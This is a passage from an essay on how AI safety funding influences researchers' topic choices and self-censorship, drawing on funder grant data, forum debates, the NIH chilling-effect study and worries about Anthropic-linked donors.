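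AI safety funders also differ from the agencies that Fast Grants criticised. The economist Donna Ginther told *Nature* that public funders are cautious because they spend taxpayers' money and have a low tolerance for failure. Coefficient Giving accepts a high chance of failure. A philanthropic funder may therefore be less likely to push researchers towards low-risk projects, but it can still push them towards projects that its staff find promising.

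### Researchers' own accounts in AI safety

When AI safety researchers describe changing projects to get funding, they nearly always leave out the project they thought best, the one they did instead, or the funding that led them to switch. The cases closest to a full account are probably Van Nostrand, who removed the self-testing procedure from her application before submitting it, and Green-Lowe, who never learned what donors expected from his lobbying group.

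Some agent foundations researchers have lost funding without switching to more fundable work. In 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) eliminated its agent foundations team when it changed strategy. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote that he had been unemployed for just over a month. The discussions that led to the decision had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and grant applications and job hunting had taken up much of it since. He still had no funding, but for the sake of his sanity and happiness he had mostly stopped worrying about it and returned to his research.

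At that point, Demski had kept his research direction but lost months of work on it. His case involves an employer ending a position rather than a grantmaker steering an applicant, but it shows that a theorist without funding may keep working unpaid, at least for a while. People with savings can do this for longer, so they are freer to ignore what funders want.

Others leave the field. *I'm leaving AI alignment* describes one person's four-year attempt to become an alignment researcher. The writer saw funding as the main requirement because it made everything else possible. They had nine months of funding between January 2019 and January 2020, thanks to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and later gave up. They did not blame anyone else and encouraged other people to stay. This looks like selection rather than adaptation, because the writer left the field instead of switching to a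 more fundable subject.

In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth wrote that he lived on grants, set his own research agenda and would make about $90,000 that year. Each grant application took about a day of attention, and he usually had a decision within a month. His experience shows that not every theorist in 2021 had to change projects to get funded. But he is one of the people whose applications succeeded, and the fund that had given him several grants has since closed.

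Claims that other people have changed their work are harder to assess. PIBBSS is an organisation that brought researchers from other sciences into AI safety. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a regrantor, someone who distributes part of a donor's money through Manifund, wrote that it seemed the organisation might be moving away from "higher variance blue sky research" towards mainstream interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside AI models. The regrantor added that this might create more opportunities for funding.

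This case has the two elements of project substitution, a move to a more popular subject and available funding for it. But the regrantor was guessing about the move and didn't claim that money was the reason. PIBBSS's staff might have decided that interpretability was a better use of their skills. Only they could say what the reason was, and they might disagree with each other.

The regrantor listed the possible move among their reservations about the grant. They thought mainstream funders had already turned to applied research and evaluations, and that Manifund's regrantors were well placed to support more speculative work. An organisation that changed subjects to please one funder could therefore become less attractive to another.

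It can also be hard to tell where the pressure to change comes from. The essay *Agent foundations* reports that people sometimes ask researchers in the field what experiments they plan to do. It calls the question understandable, but explains that these researchers study what agents have in common whatever they are made of, so they don't need to test particular ones. Ruth will hear the question from colleagues and friends as well as grantmakers. If she adds experiments after hearing it repeatedly, money may be only part of the reason.

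Some funders discuss changes with applicants openly. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in the first round of its Alignment Project and shortlisted 101. Its staff then worked with the shortlisted applicants to "sharpen their theory of change", or their explanation of how the work would lead to a useful result. UK AISI eventually announced 60 grants, so applicants had good reason to take suggestions seriously. Some may have improved their projects, and others may have agreed to changes they privately thought were mistakes, but readers can't tell which from a list of the funded projects.

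Few researchers admit to switching projects to get funding, but that is weak evidence that switching is rare. A researcher who admits it is telling their current funder that it is paying for their second choice. People who have left the field have much less to lose by speaking, so accounts of leaving should be easier to find even if switching is more common. Researchers may also change their minds after they switch. After a year of building tests, Ruth could easily come to believe that they were the better project all along, and she would then not mention a compromise even if she answered an interviewer honestly.

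### Alice, Bob and visible results

*The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) makes the best-known argument that AI safety research has drifted towards the wrong problems. Wentworth wrote that most of the field chooses easy problems over ones that might decide whether humanity survives, like a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because the light is better there. He took this as given and tried to explain how it had happened. His argument barely involves researchers guessing at what funders want.

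He imagined two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who each get a short grant or a place on a training programme. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when the people checking it could be fooled. After a few months she understands why this is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical work on AI governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge an answer. He has some simple results to show and feels he is making progress, so he continues and funders keep paying him.

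Neither Alice nor Bob has tailored their work to funders. Bob is doing what he wanted to do from the start. Alice switched to governance because of what she learned about the problem, not because she thought it would be easier to fund. In another version of her story, she keeps working until funders see that she has produced nothing and stop paying her. In that case, the funders are selecting for visible results, which are much easier to measure than an effect on humanity's survival.

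This kind of selection can change a field quickly. Suppose 100 people start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones. Each year, 80 per cent of those on easy problems produce enough results to continue, compared with 20 per cent of those on hard problems. After two years, 64 people are left on the easy problems and four on the hard ones. The share of the field working on easy problems has risen from half to 94 per cent, although nobody has written a misleading proposal or dropped a project to get funding.

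Wentworth thought selection was the largest part of the explanation but not all of it. His third character, Carol, starts on the same problem as Alice and notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check it. She can't see where to begin, so she turns back to something easier and justifies the choice afterwards. She might argue that the easier work will help with near-term AI systems, which can then solve the harder problem. Her friends treat her work as useful, which is enough encouragement that she would probably do the same even if she were rich.

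Wentworth's proposed remedies fit this diagnosis. He wanted the field to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics PhD graduate, and to give them a community mostly separate from the existing one. He blamed effective altruism's student groups for bringing in people who could not work out how to approach the hardest problems. Five years of unconditional salary might bring back a theorist who had set aside her work for money, but it would not help Alice if she has no idea how to proceed.

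Even if his account is right, applicants could still tailor their projects indirectly. Once they notice that funders renew grants for people with results, they have a reason to choose projects that produce results within a year. Ruth's tests will produce numbers by the spring, but her work on the theorem may have produced only a list of failed approaches by then. If she picks the tests for that reason, she has changed her project to suit the funder, even if the funder has never expressed a preference between theory and experiments.

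Wentworth acknowledged that the easy problems could be the right ones. A reviewer on LessWrong went further, writing that much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was "actually correct prioritization by tractability", meaning by how likely extra effort is to produce progress. On this view, Bob is right to work where he can achieve something, and funders are right to keep paying him.

Suppose solving Alice's problem would be worth 100 and she has a 1 per cent chance of doing it. Solving Bob's would be worth 10, and he has a 30 per cent chance. The expected value is 1 for Alice and 3 for Bob, so a sensible funder with one grant would choose Bob. But Wentworth thinks the hard problems are bottlenecks. If Bob's result is worth nothing unless somebody also solves Alice's problem, and there is a 5 per cent chance of that, the expected value of his work falls from 3 to 0.15. The disagreement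 is therefore mostly about whether results on easier problems are worth much by themselves, or can at least help to solve the harder ones, and evidence about funders won't resolve it.

The same reviewer thought Wentworth was largely complaining that other researchers' taste differed from his, and that he had some checkable facts wrong, including the technical background of people on one training programme. The reviewer wrote that the field was growing every year, as were many approaches within agent foundations. The review also cited Leo Gao's comment that in many fields most work is poor, partly because of bad incentives, but a few people do good work anyway. Another reviewer found much of the essay insightful, especially Carol's story, but doubted that researchers need to aim directly at solving the whole problem. This reviewer thought people with good research taste could also do great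 alignment work by following their curiosity.

### A large grant for theory

In July 2026, Coefficient Giving made its largest ever AI safety grant to Resolution, an organisation that is betting on theory. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (2026) describes a base grant of $108 million, with $52 million more depending on how well hiring goes and how much computing power it needs. The grant was confirmed only six weeks after the first conversation. The full $160 million is about a sixth of the $1 billion that Coefficient expected to give in 2026.

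Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, founded Resolution with colleagues from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. One of the founders, Daniel Murfet, had given up a tenured position in pure mathematics for this research. In its launch announcement, Resolution said it would look for principled reasons to expect that an AI system that behaves well in tests will behave well elsewhere. One aim is to prove that certain training methods would make unsafe behaviour acceptably rare, given enough training and data. The founders don't expect to prove this for real neural networks, so they plan to prove it under simplifying assumptions and then make actual training match those assumptions as closely as they can.

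The founders are also betting on automation. They argue that AI systems can now do useful mathematics, and point to the recent disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture. But producing a lot of automated research is valuable only if people can tell real progress from apparent progress. The founders think theory helps with this, because they can check for mistakes with proofs as well as experiments. They admit that every one of their research bets could fail and that automation might not work in time.

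This grant makes it hard to argue that Coefficient won't pay for theory. The grant for Tsimerman's institute, which is meant to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety, is further evidence that it will. Both grants also look a little like what Wentworth asked for in 2024, which was more people with advanced technical training. Experimental work still receives plenty of money. Coefficient Giving also described grants of more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they are misaligned, and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

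The Resolution grant is weaker evidence about whether funders neglected theory when Wentworth was writing. Resolution's founders observed that no large AI alignment organisation focused on theory, although some smaller ones were growing. Coefficient could reasonably have become keener on theory by 2026, since AI systems had become much better at mathematics. It may also have been willing to fund theory all along but never received such a large proposal from people with this much experience. In either case, the grant is consistent with Wentworth's argument about visible results, because the founders already had plenty of them.

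A theorist who reads about the grant still has to guess whether Coefficient liked the theory, the automation, the size of the plan or the founders' reputations. The founders expected one large organisation to raise money more easily than several small ones. Someone who wants to prove a theorem alone and without automation can't assume that Coefficient is now open to funding that.

Ruth has some reason for hope, because agent foundations is among the research areas that interest Resolution, though the organisation expected to cover only some of them at first. It was aiming for 40 to 80 staff within two years and had a small budget for grants to outside researchers. But it wasn't planning to hire people who still needed substantial mentoring, and the founders worried that recruiting experienced researchers might leave fewer opportunities for younger ones.

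If Ruth had shelved her theorem in 2025 because she thought the main funder didn't want theory, she would have learned of the grant about a year later. She could apply to Resolution as a theorist, but her most recent work would be a set of tests for language models. She would have to explain why she had stopped the research she now wanted funded.

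## Work and criticism withheld for fear of losing money

Ruth also still has her write-up of another grantee's flawed evaluation, which she held back because her own grant was up for renewal. Even a slight fear of losing the grant is enough to keep her silent. Suppose the renewal is worth $100,000 and she sees a 5 per cent chance of losing it if she publishes, an expected loss of $5,000. If the write-up would save each of 50 research groups $2,000 of wasted work, the field would gain $100,000. But nobody will pay Ruth for it, so she would take all the risk for other people's benefit.

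Self-censorship leaves fewer traces than other kinds of tailoring. An investigator can compare a reframed application with the papers that follow it, and a researcher who switches projects still produces work on the new one. Ruth's funder sees only that she delivered her tests. It can't reassure her about a document it doesn't know exists, and an outsider can't tell her apart from a researcher who never noticed the flaw.

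Even someone who knew about the draft might misread why she withheld it. She might have done so because she likes the people who built the evaluation, or because she expects their friends to review her next paper. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* cites surveys in which many academics said they would discriminate against conservatives in decisions about jobs, grants and publications, and right-leaning academics censored themselves more than left-leaning ones. The same colleagues often judge all three, so a researcher who fears them may not separate her worry about money from her other worries.

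### Publishing "Democratising Risk"

The fullest public account comes from existential risk studies, a field that examines catastrophes that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. AI safety is part of that field, and some of the same philanthropists fund both.

In late 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer, of the Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, published "Democratising Risk", which argued that the field lacked a rigorous and safe method. It criticised what they called the techno-utopian approach, which judges a catastrophe largely by whether it would stop technologically advanced beings from filling the universe.

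Cremer wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, that the paper was the most emotionally draining she and Kemp had ever written. The published version was the 28th, and more than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because they were likely to be sceptical. The two lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" in arguments over whether to publish, whether funders would turn against them and their institutions, and whether the scholars they criticised would be upset.

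Some people, many of them senior scholars, privately warned Cremer and Kemp that criticising central figures in effective altruism would make it impossible to get money from funders such as Open Philanthropy. According to Cremer, the same people tried to stop the paper's publication. Others thanked the pair for "standing in the firing line" and said they would not have dared to write it. Some agreed with the arguments but asked not to be named. Cremer wrote that she and Kemp didn't know whether the fears about funding were warranted.

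William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, replied that it pained him to hear this. He offered to fund or otherwise encourage in-depth criticism of the movement's ideas and the practical conclusions people drew from them, and he asked for suggestions. The offer was more useful than a general statement that criticism was welcome, because a critic could accept it. But it was less useful to the people who had asked Cremer not to name them, since accepting it would have meant identifying themselves to one of the movement's most prominent figures.

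Another reply came from someone who had spent three years at the Centre for Effective Altruism and was about to start a job at Open Philanthropy. The commenter pointed out that Kemp's centre didn't appear in Open Philanthropy's grants database, and so had no funding from it to lose. Cremer's institute had received a steady flow of grants, and the commenter found it inconceivable that one paper would end them. The commenter had also heard many private conversations among leaders and funders, and had looked for a "smoking gun" and found none.

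That is a good answer to the fear that Open Philanthropy would cancel a grant, but the senior scholars also worried about future funding. A centre without a grant may hope to get one, and a researcher on a short contract may soon need a job somewhere that has one. The lack of known reprisals is also weaker evidence than it seems, because even a vindictive funder would have few people to punish if most critics kept quiet.

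Cremer largely agreed with the commenter about Open Philanthropy. She had asked the senior scholars for their evidence and found it unconvincing, and her own dealings with its staff suggested the opposite. She was more concerned about intermediaries who influenced junior researchers' jobs and funding and acted as if Open Philanthropy would retaliate. If four such people each read a critical draft, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of advising against publication for fear of the funder, only 41 per cent of drafts would draw no warning. This could happen even if the funder had never objected to anything.

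Cremer's account shows that some influential people had this fear, but not how common it was. Even if only one scholar in ten feared retaliation, a group of 20 reviewers would have about a 61 per cent chance of including at least two who did. Hostility also had sources other than money. Cremer thought the best predictor of how badly reviewers reacted was how strongly they identified with effective altruism.

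Another commenter suggested instead that a manager who thinks a paper is poor might blame the funders to avoid a painful argument. The commenter offered no evidence that this had happened to Cremer or Kemp, and another reader called the comment character assassination. But the possibility complicates any second-hand report of what funders will tolerate, because it is easier to tell a colleague that the funders won't like a paper than that it isn't good enough.

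### Whether anyone can test a claim about missing work

About ten people, most working on existential risk, wrote *Doing EA Better* (2023) anonymously. Most lived on insecure, grant-dependent work or on savings while they applied for funding. They expected many effective altruists to agree with much of what they wrote, but thought that saying so in public would put people's careers and future grants at risk.

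They thought effective altruists welcomed shallow criticism but resisted deep criticism. A shallow critique might propose rating a project 12 per cent higher, while a deep one suggests that the movement is doing something fundamentally wrong, or challenges its prominent figures. By this standard, Ruth's write-up about one faulty evaluation is fairly shallow. It would be deep if she argued that evaluations in general give people false confidence and that the funder should stop paying for them.

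The group believed that funders sincerely valued disagreement, as they said, but still found it hard to rely on their word. Few deep critiques seemed to get money. Grantmakers had similar backgrounds and opinions, and donors had close social ties to leading scholars. Members of the group had also seen grantmakers publicly dismiss scientific work because the researchers did not share enough of the movement's views. The shortage of funded critiques is the weakest of these reasons, since lists of grants leave out people who were rejected or never applied. Public dismissals are much better evidence because applicants who see them don't have to guess how those grantmakers treat disagreement.

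John Halstead, a researcher who had worked at a leading effective altruist organisation, disputed much of the post. The group replied that there were few examples of suppressed work to point to because the chilling effect had stopped people from publishing it. Halstead thought it was somewhat self-fulfilling to publish under a pseudonym and then cite that as evidence that people need pseudonyms. He named critics who had done well, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, who challenged the movement's views on economic growth when he was very young and was "richly rewarded". He also hadn't seen evidence that Cremer and Kemp had received the treatment they described.

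The group was right that nobody can list work that people have kept secret. For the same reason, the shortage of published critiques can't support the claim either. Ten deep critiques in a year might be all that anyone wanted to write, or a tenth of what people had drafted.

The claim that fear of losing money suppresses criticism can be tested, though not by counting forum posts. If it is true, researchers with permanent jobs should publish more deep criticism than researchers with similar opinions who are on one-year grants. People with no funding left to lose, such as some groups whose areas Good Ventures left in 2024, should become more outspoken, though resentment could have the same effect. Researchers who withhold criticism should also have unpublished drafts, which they could report in an anonymous survey.

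The theory would become untestable if the meaning of "deep" changed with the outcome. The group suggested that a critic's seniority might affect how deep a critique is, and counted a style that readers are likely to find hostile as one sign of depth. If a critique were classified as shallow because it won praise, no rewarded critic could be evidence against the theory. A fair test would require classifying critiques by their content before checking how readers and funders had responded.

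In later comments, the group said it would probably stay anonymous until "costly signals" showed that deep criticism was safe. It thought the most important step was to bring people with a much wider range of opinions into decisions about grants and jobs. If funders did that and the group still stayed anonymous, fear of losing money would seem less likely to be its main reason.

The post also describes an article that someone entered in a contest for criticism of effective altruism. The article warned about conflicts of interest, including the risks of taking money from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. The author used a pseudonym for fear of harming their career, and the article won nothing. Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, later collapsed, and with it a fund that had become a major source of money for existential risk research. Fear did not stop the author from publishing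 the warning, though, and readers might have paid it just as little attention if the author had signed it.

Other forum discussions have reached a similar deadlock. One commenter on *The Culture of Fear in Effective Altruism* said they had given up suggesting improvements to organisations because people took every suggestion as sabotage. Another, who had upvoted the post, said they had never come across the problem and asked for examples. *speak the truth even if your voice trembles* argues that most such fears come from imposter syndrome, at least among people acting in good faith. That may be true, but people who have never been afraid can't easily judge how many others are, because they mostly see the criticism that people did make.

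### Grantees who criticise AI companies

Open Philanthropy's critics also suspected that its grantees were reluctant to criticise AI companies. In reply, Luke Muehlhauser posted about 30 links to public criticism of leading AI companies by Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees. Most were short posts on X, but they also included an essay on Anthropic's interpretability research, an index grading companies on safety, and an open letter about the right to warn the public of AI risks. Several grantees had graded companies for the index, and several had signed the letter.

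A colleague of Muehlhauser's had gathered the examples, and he called them a convenience sample. When a reader queried some of the names, the colleague found that two of the writers worked for a publication that Open Philanthropy had never funded. The corrected list still shows that grantees can criticise AI companies under their own names. But it links to posts by fewer than 20 people, and Open Philanthropy's grantees employ far more, so it doesn't show how many others wanted to criticise the companies and decided not to.

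The list is better evidence that grantees will criticise AI companies than that they will criticise the funder. Muehlhauser had just written that the companies' safety precautions were inadequate and that grantees criticised them too rarely, so a grantee who attacked a company was agreeing with him. The hundreds of grantees who disagreed with his team about basic premises are more relevant to whether grantees will criticise the funder. But a grantee can doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe without criticising the people who decide on grants.

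One commenter in the same discussion accepted that Open Philanthropy was happy to work with its critics, but guessed that Good Ventures was much less willing. The commenter thought that publicly criticising Good Ventures or Dustin Moskovitz could well affect whether a grant went through, and that criticising Open Philanthropy might also hurt, though much less. If this guess is right, a grantmaker could honestly tell an applicant that criticism was welcome but couldn't promise that it wouldn't affect the grant.

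People can also face pressure before they write anything. A LessWrong commenter who was disappointed with Open Philanthropy's policy work described a strong expectation that people around the organisation would check with others before speaking or acting, and thought this circle criticised action much more readily than inaction. The commenter also claimed to have seen Open Philanthropy try to block or restrain several efforts to explain AI risks plainly to policymakers, apparently because it considered the messengers too inexperienced. The commenter conceded that some of this gatekeeping might have prevented harm, and thought the blocking had become less severe. A policy group that drops a briefing after being discouraged in this way might fear losing its grant, or it might have accepted good advice.

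### Scientists whose grants Congress attacked

The best measurements of how researchers censor themselves when their funding is threatened come from American health research. A dispute over NIH grants for research on sexual behaviour began in 2003, when Congressman Patrick Toomey proposed cancelling five grants. The House of Representatives rejected his amendment by two votes. A few months later, a congressional staffer accidentally sent NIH a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers, most of whom studied sexual behaviour or drug use. NIH reviewed the grants, defended all of them and cut none.

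For *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) interviewed 30 of the researchers whose grants had come under attack, then sent a survey to all 162. Eighty-two replied, two to three years after the dispute.

| What researchers reported | Share of the 82 |
|---|---|
| Thought the dispute had created a chilling effect | 71% |
| Removed "red flag" words from later NIH applications | 51% |
| Dropped studies or chose not to renew them | 17% |
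| Altered studies to make them less politically sensitive | 7% |
| Became more likely to seek money outside NIH | 25% |
| Thought they were now less likely to get NIH money | 34% |
| Made a specific career change because of the dispute | 5% (four people) |

Kempner used "self-censorship" for all the changes researchers made to their work because of the dispute, including changes in wording. Many of those who removed words were only reframing their projects. The researchers who dropped studies are closer to Ruth. One team only needed to revise a proposal about men who have sex with men in response to reviewers' comments, but held it back because NIH seemed unlikely to want such research. Of the four people who changed careers, two moved to research jobs with guaranteed salaries, one left the country, and one left academic research.

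More than half the researchers thought NIH had become less likely to fund research on sexual behaviour, but only about a third thought their own chances had fallen. Kempner attributes this difference to researchers expecting self-censorship to protect them. A survey that asked AI safety researchers only whether they expected to lose funding could therefore miss those who don't expect to lose it because they already censor themselves.

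About 10 per cent of the researchers instead took pride in having been on the list, and a few saw it as a reason to finish and publicise the work. But Kempner found that even these researchers censored themselves in some ways.

Her figures are rough. Only half the researchers responded, so if none of the others had dropped a study, the true share would be 9 per cent, and if all of them had, 58 per cent. People with strong feelings may have been keener to take part, but three refused because they feared someone might subpoena the data. Participants also had to remember why they had made decisions years earlier, and Kempner had no comparison group of similar researchers whom Congress had left alone. She acknowledged that her study couldn't show the dispute had caused the changes. Searching NIH's grant database wouldn't settle the matter either, because researchers had removed the words she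 would have searched for.

AI safety grantees would probably withhold less than the researchers in this study, since most have never had politicians single out their projects as a waste of money. The study also concerns research topics rather than criticism of a funder. It is most relevant to the argument that Open Philanthropy's record should have reassured people, because NIH had publicly defended every grant on the list and many of the researchers still held back.

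### Donors who work at an AI company

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 may give AI safety groups a new set of donors to worry about. The company's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, valued that promise at $112 billion at the offer price. Anthropic also matches employees' gifts of shares. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so a group that hopes for some of this money has a reason to avoid offending them before then.

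A nonprofit with many small donors could still lose money by criticising a company if many of those donors work there. Suppose a nonprofit has a budget of $5 million and gets 40 per cent of it from 200 Anthropic employees, who each give $10,000. Losing one donor would matter little, but they all own shares in Anthropic, so a damning report on the company could offend many of them at once. If a third stopped giving, the nonprofit would lose about $670,000. If they had all given through one fund, its manager could withdraw the whole $2 million.

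Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, led work on a new version of the company's safety policy. The policy recommends that large AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and it requires that these reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported in March 2026 that Karnofsky had acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become a major source of donations for the kinds of nonprofits that might do the reviewing.

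Donors could change what the field says about Anthropic even if nobody censors themselves. An Effective Altruism Forum user quoted by Transformer expected donors in the AI industry to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them" and to favour charities that suited their interests. Harsher critics would then keep talking but have less money, which would be a selection effect. A forum essay published soon afterwards predicted that, within five years, money from Anthropic shares would make up more than 40 per cent of funding for AI safety nonprofits. It also predicted that groups calling for binding limits on AI development would grow more slowly than the rest. If both came true, that would be fairly good evidence of selection, but it wouldn't show whether any group had softened its reports.

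Donors may also hear less disagreement in private. A donor adviser warned of this in *Incoming money, integrity, and collective action problems*, quoting James Özden, a foundation employee who had noticed that people "agree with your ideas more and even laugh at your jokes". The adviser urged charities to be honest with Anthropic's staff and to apply to specialist funds instead of pitching to the staff directly. The adviser disclosed that their job involves recommending such funds, which one reader considered a significant conflict of interest.

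Worries about Anthropic's influence predate its listing, because Moskovitz and Cari Tuna were early investors. In 2025 they moved their stake to a nonprofit so that they wouldn't profit from it personally, according to Pollard. One LessWrong commenter had heard a few people complain that Open Philanthropy, concerned about the effect on Anthropic, made it harder to advocate AI safety policies in public. This second-hand report of unnamed people's impressions is weak evidence. No AI safety group appears to have said publicly that it held back a specific criticism to please Anthropic's staff, although a group that had done so would be unlikely to announce it.

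Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reported that prominent figures in AI safety openly broke with Anthropic before its listing. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the first day of trading, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company in September over safety concerns. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Adler didn't name these researchers, and it is unclear whether any of them would have minded being named.

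Coxon and Adler had both left the AI companies they worked for, so neither case shows what a nonprofit hoping for Anthropic donations would be willing to publish. Holly Elmore has publicly accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group, PauseAI US, because it serves Anthropic's interests. She had no Coefficient grant to lose by making the accusation.

Some groups refuse certain donations, which limits how much they could lose. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It told Transformer that it was usually stricter and had turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from AI company employees when Transformer's article appeared. Without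 a policy, a group may have to decide whether to accept a large gift from an Anthropic employee while it is drafting a report on Anthropic.

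## Waves of popular research topics

A funder could unintentionally start a wave of research on evaluations if many researchers made Ruth's choice at about the same time. Papers on evaluations would multiply, theory would look abandoned, and newcomers would conclude that evaluations were the important subject.

### How a call could start a wave

A funder might publish a call for proposals on evaluations. Some applicants would switch to the subject, and others would present their existing work as a kind of evaluation. Their papers would come out a year or two later. A student who saw far more papers on evaluations than before would take this as a sign that experts think the subject matters, and many of the mentors available to the student would have grants for evaluations. The funder's next call would then attract strong proposals from people trained in evaluations, which would make the first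 call seem like a good decision.

Training newcomers can make a wave last, but it doesn't increase the topic's share of the field. Suppose 20 of a field's 200 researchers work on evaluations, and a funder's call for proposals brings in 30 of the others, raising the share from 10 to 25 per cent. If everyone then trains one newcomer in their own subject, the field doubles to 400 people, 100 of them in evaluations. The share is still 25 per cent, perhaps years after the funder spent its money. It would rise further only if newcomers entered evaluations faster than the mentors there could bring them in.

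Even a small funding call can attract many applicants. In 2026 the Corrigibility Research Fund offered money for research on AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off, a fairly theoretical subject. According to Manifund, its first round awarded $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants. Some applicants had probably worked on the subject for years, since the fund also paid $75,000 in prizes for existing research. Others may have moved to it for the call or merely relabelled a project, but the number of applications doesn't show how many did.

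### Open Philanthropy's grants in 2024 and since

The best-known evidence that funders created a wave of research is a 2024 analysis that sorted Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants for that year by subject. Of the $28 million total, 68 per cent (about $19 million) went to evaluations and benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. Most of this came from a single call for proposals, which Open Philanthropy opened in November 2023 for benchmarks that test AI agents on realistic tasks.

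That figure covers only the $28 million of grants in the public database. Open Philanthropy put its technical safety spending for 2024 at about $50 million, so the share that went to evaluations could have been anywhere from 38 per cent, if they received none of the other $22 million, to 82 per cent, if they received all of it. An applicant who saw the database figure could still easily have decided that the field's main funder wanted evaluations.

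One year's grants also depend on which calls for proposals paid out that year. A funder that ran a call for evaluations one year and a call for interpretability the next would seem to favor each in turn, even if it valued them equally. In 2025 Open Philanthropy's main technical call covered 21 areas, only some of which involved testing models.

Coefficient Giving has published no breakdown by research topic for 2025 or 2026. Repeating the 2024 analysis would not produce a reliable one, because Manifund found that the 2026 grants to Resolution, Redwood Research and Tsimerman's institute were missing from Coefficient's public database. Those grants total at least $240 million, compared with $287 million listed for the year so far under the two Coefficient funds that Manifund tracks.

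Four AI safety grants that Coefficient Giving described in September 2026, totalling about $308 million, give a rough guide to its priorities. About 55 per cent of the money went to mathematical work at Resolution and Tsimerman's institute, 23 per cent to Redwood, and 22 per cent to Epoch AI, which works on data and economics as well as benchmarks. Coefficient picked these grants to illustrate ambition, so they aren't a fair sample, and they cover different numbers of years. Still, a funder preoccupied with evaluations would be unlikely to divide its money this way.

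Large grants also make topics harder to trace to funders' preferences. Coefficient made most of its grants above $20 million for AI and other catastrophic risks in 2026, and grants that large often support a whole organisation. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names five principal supporters of the research group, whose plans cover four areas, including expanding its technical team. The group's leaders can choose many of its topics after the money arrives, so a junior researcher there has more reason to guess the research director's preferences than the grantmaker's.

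### A genealogy of the field

A genealogy of AI safety, posted on LessWrong in July 2026, lists 323 events in the field's funding and research from 2005 to June 2026, including new organisations, important papers and grants. The compiler tied each event to a primary source and recorded its year, the people or organisation involved, any sum of money, and one of 18 research directions. For 23 directions, the compiler also counted preprints whose titles or abstracts contained certain phrases. In a broader search, the compiler counted each AI safety preprint once, however many phrases it matched.

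| Year | Interpretability | RLHF | All AI safety | Interpretability per 100 safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 69 | 25 | 351 | 20 |
| 2022 | 81 | 43 | 427 | 19 |
| 2023 | 125 | 275 | 890 | 14 |
| 2024 | 257 | 1,010 | 2,191 | 12 |
| 2025 | 657 | 1,777 | 3,813 | 17 |

Interpretability papers increased almost tenfold in four years, although the genealogy records only $1.04 million in itemised grants for the subject. The compiler calculated that interpretability had about 37 times as many papers as expected from its grants at the field's average number of papers per dollar.

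The last column, calculated from the other figures, makes the wave look less dramatic because AI safety papers as a whole grew slightly faster than interpretability papers. Interpretability papers declined relative to AI safety papers until 2024, then partly recovered in 2025. The comparison is approximate because the searches used different phrases and the broader count may omit some interpretability papers.

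Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, had a far bigger wave. The number of papers on it increased 71-fold, although the genealogy contains no itemised grants for it. AI companies adopted RLHF and related methods as a standard way to train chatbots, which gave researchers everywhere a reason to study them. A topic that started in AI safety can therefore grow quickly without a funder's call for proposals, as long as companies need it.

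The figure of 37 for interpretability is much less reliable. The genealogy assigns $326 million to "field-building", which includes training programmes and government schemes, and some of that money presumably trained people in interpretability. If just 5 per cent of it did, interpretability's funding would be about $17 million instead of $1 million, and its paper count would be only about twice what would be expected from that funding.

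The genealogy also leaves out company budgets. *The state of global AI safety research*, from a research-data project called the Emerging Technology Observatory, found that American universities and companies lead the field. The genealogy counts papers by company researchers but not the salaries and computing power that produced them, so subjects that companies favour seem to produce results with almost no funding. For example, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power over four years to a team working on superintelligence, but the genealogy's totals don't include this because the promise had no dollar value attached.

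The genealogy's record of philanthropic money also has large gaps. For evaluations, it lists $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, less than a tenth of what the 2024 analysis found for one year. Across all years and subjects, it lists $177 million from the same funder, about half of what Coefficient says it committed in 2025 alone. These gaps may explain the compiler's conclusion that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023.

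Later work could fill some of these gaps. *Announcing Trace* (2026) introduced a Manifund database with more than 4,500 grants and $2.8 billion in AI safety funding, some of it estimated, compared with 79 itemised grants in the genealogy. But Trace sorts grants by broad cause, so to find out which research topics the grants paid for, someone would still have to read thousands of descriptions, some of which will be reframed.

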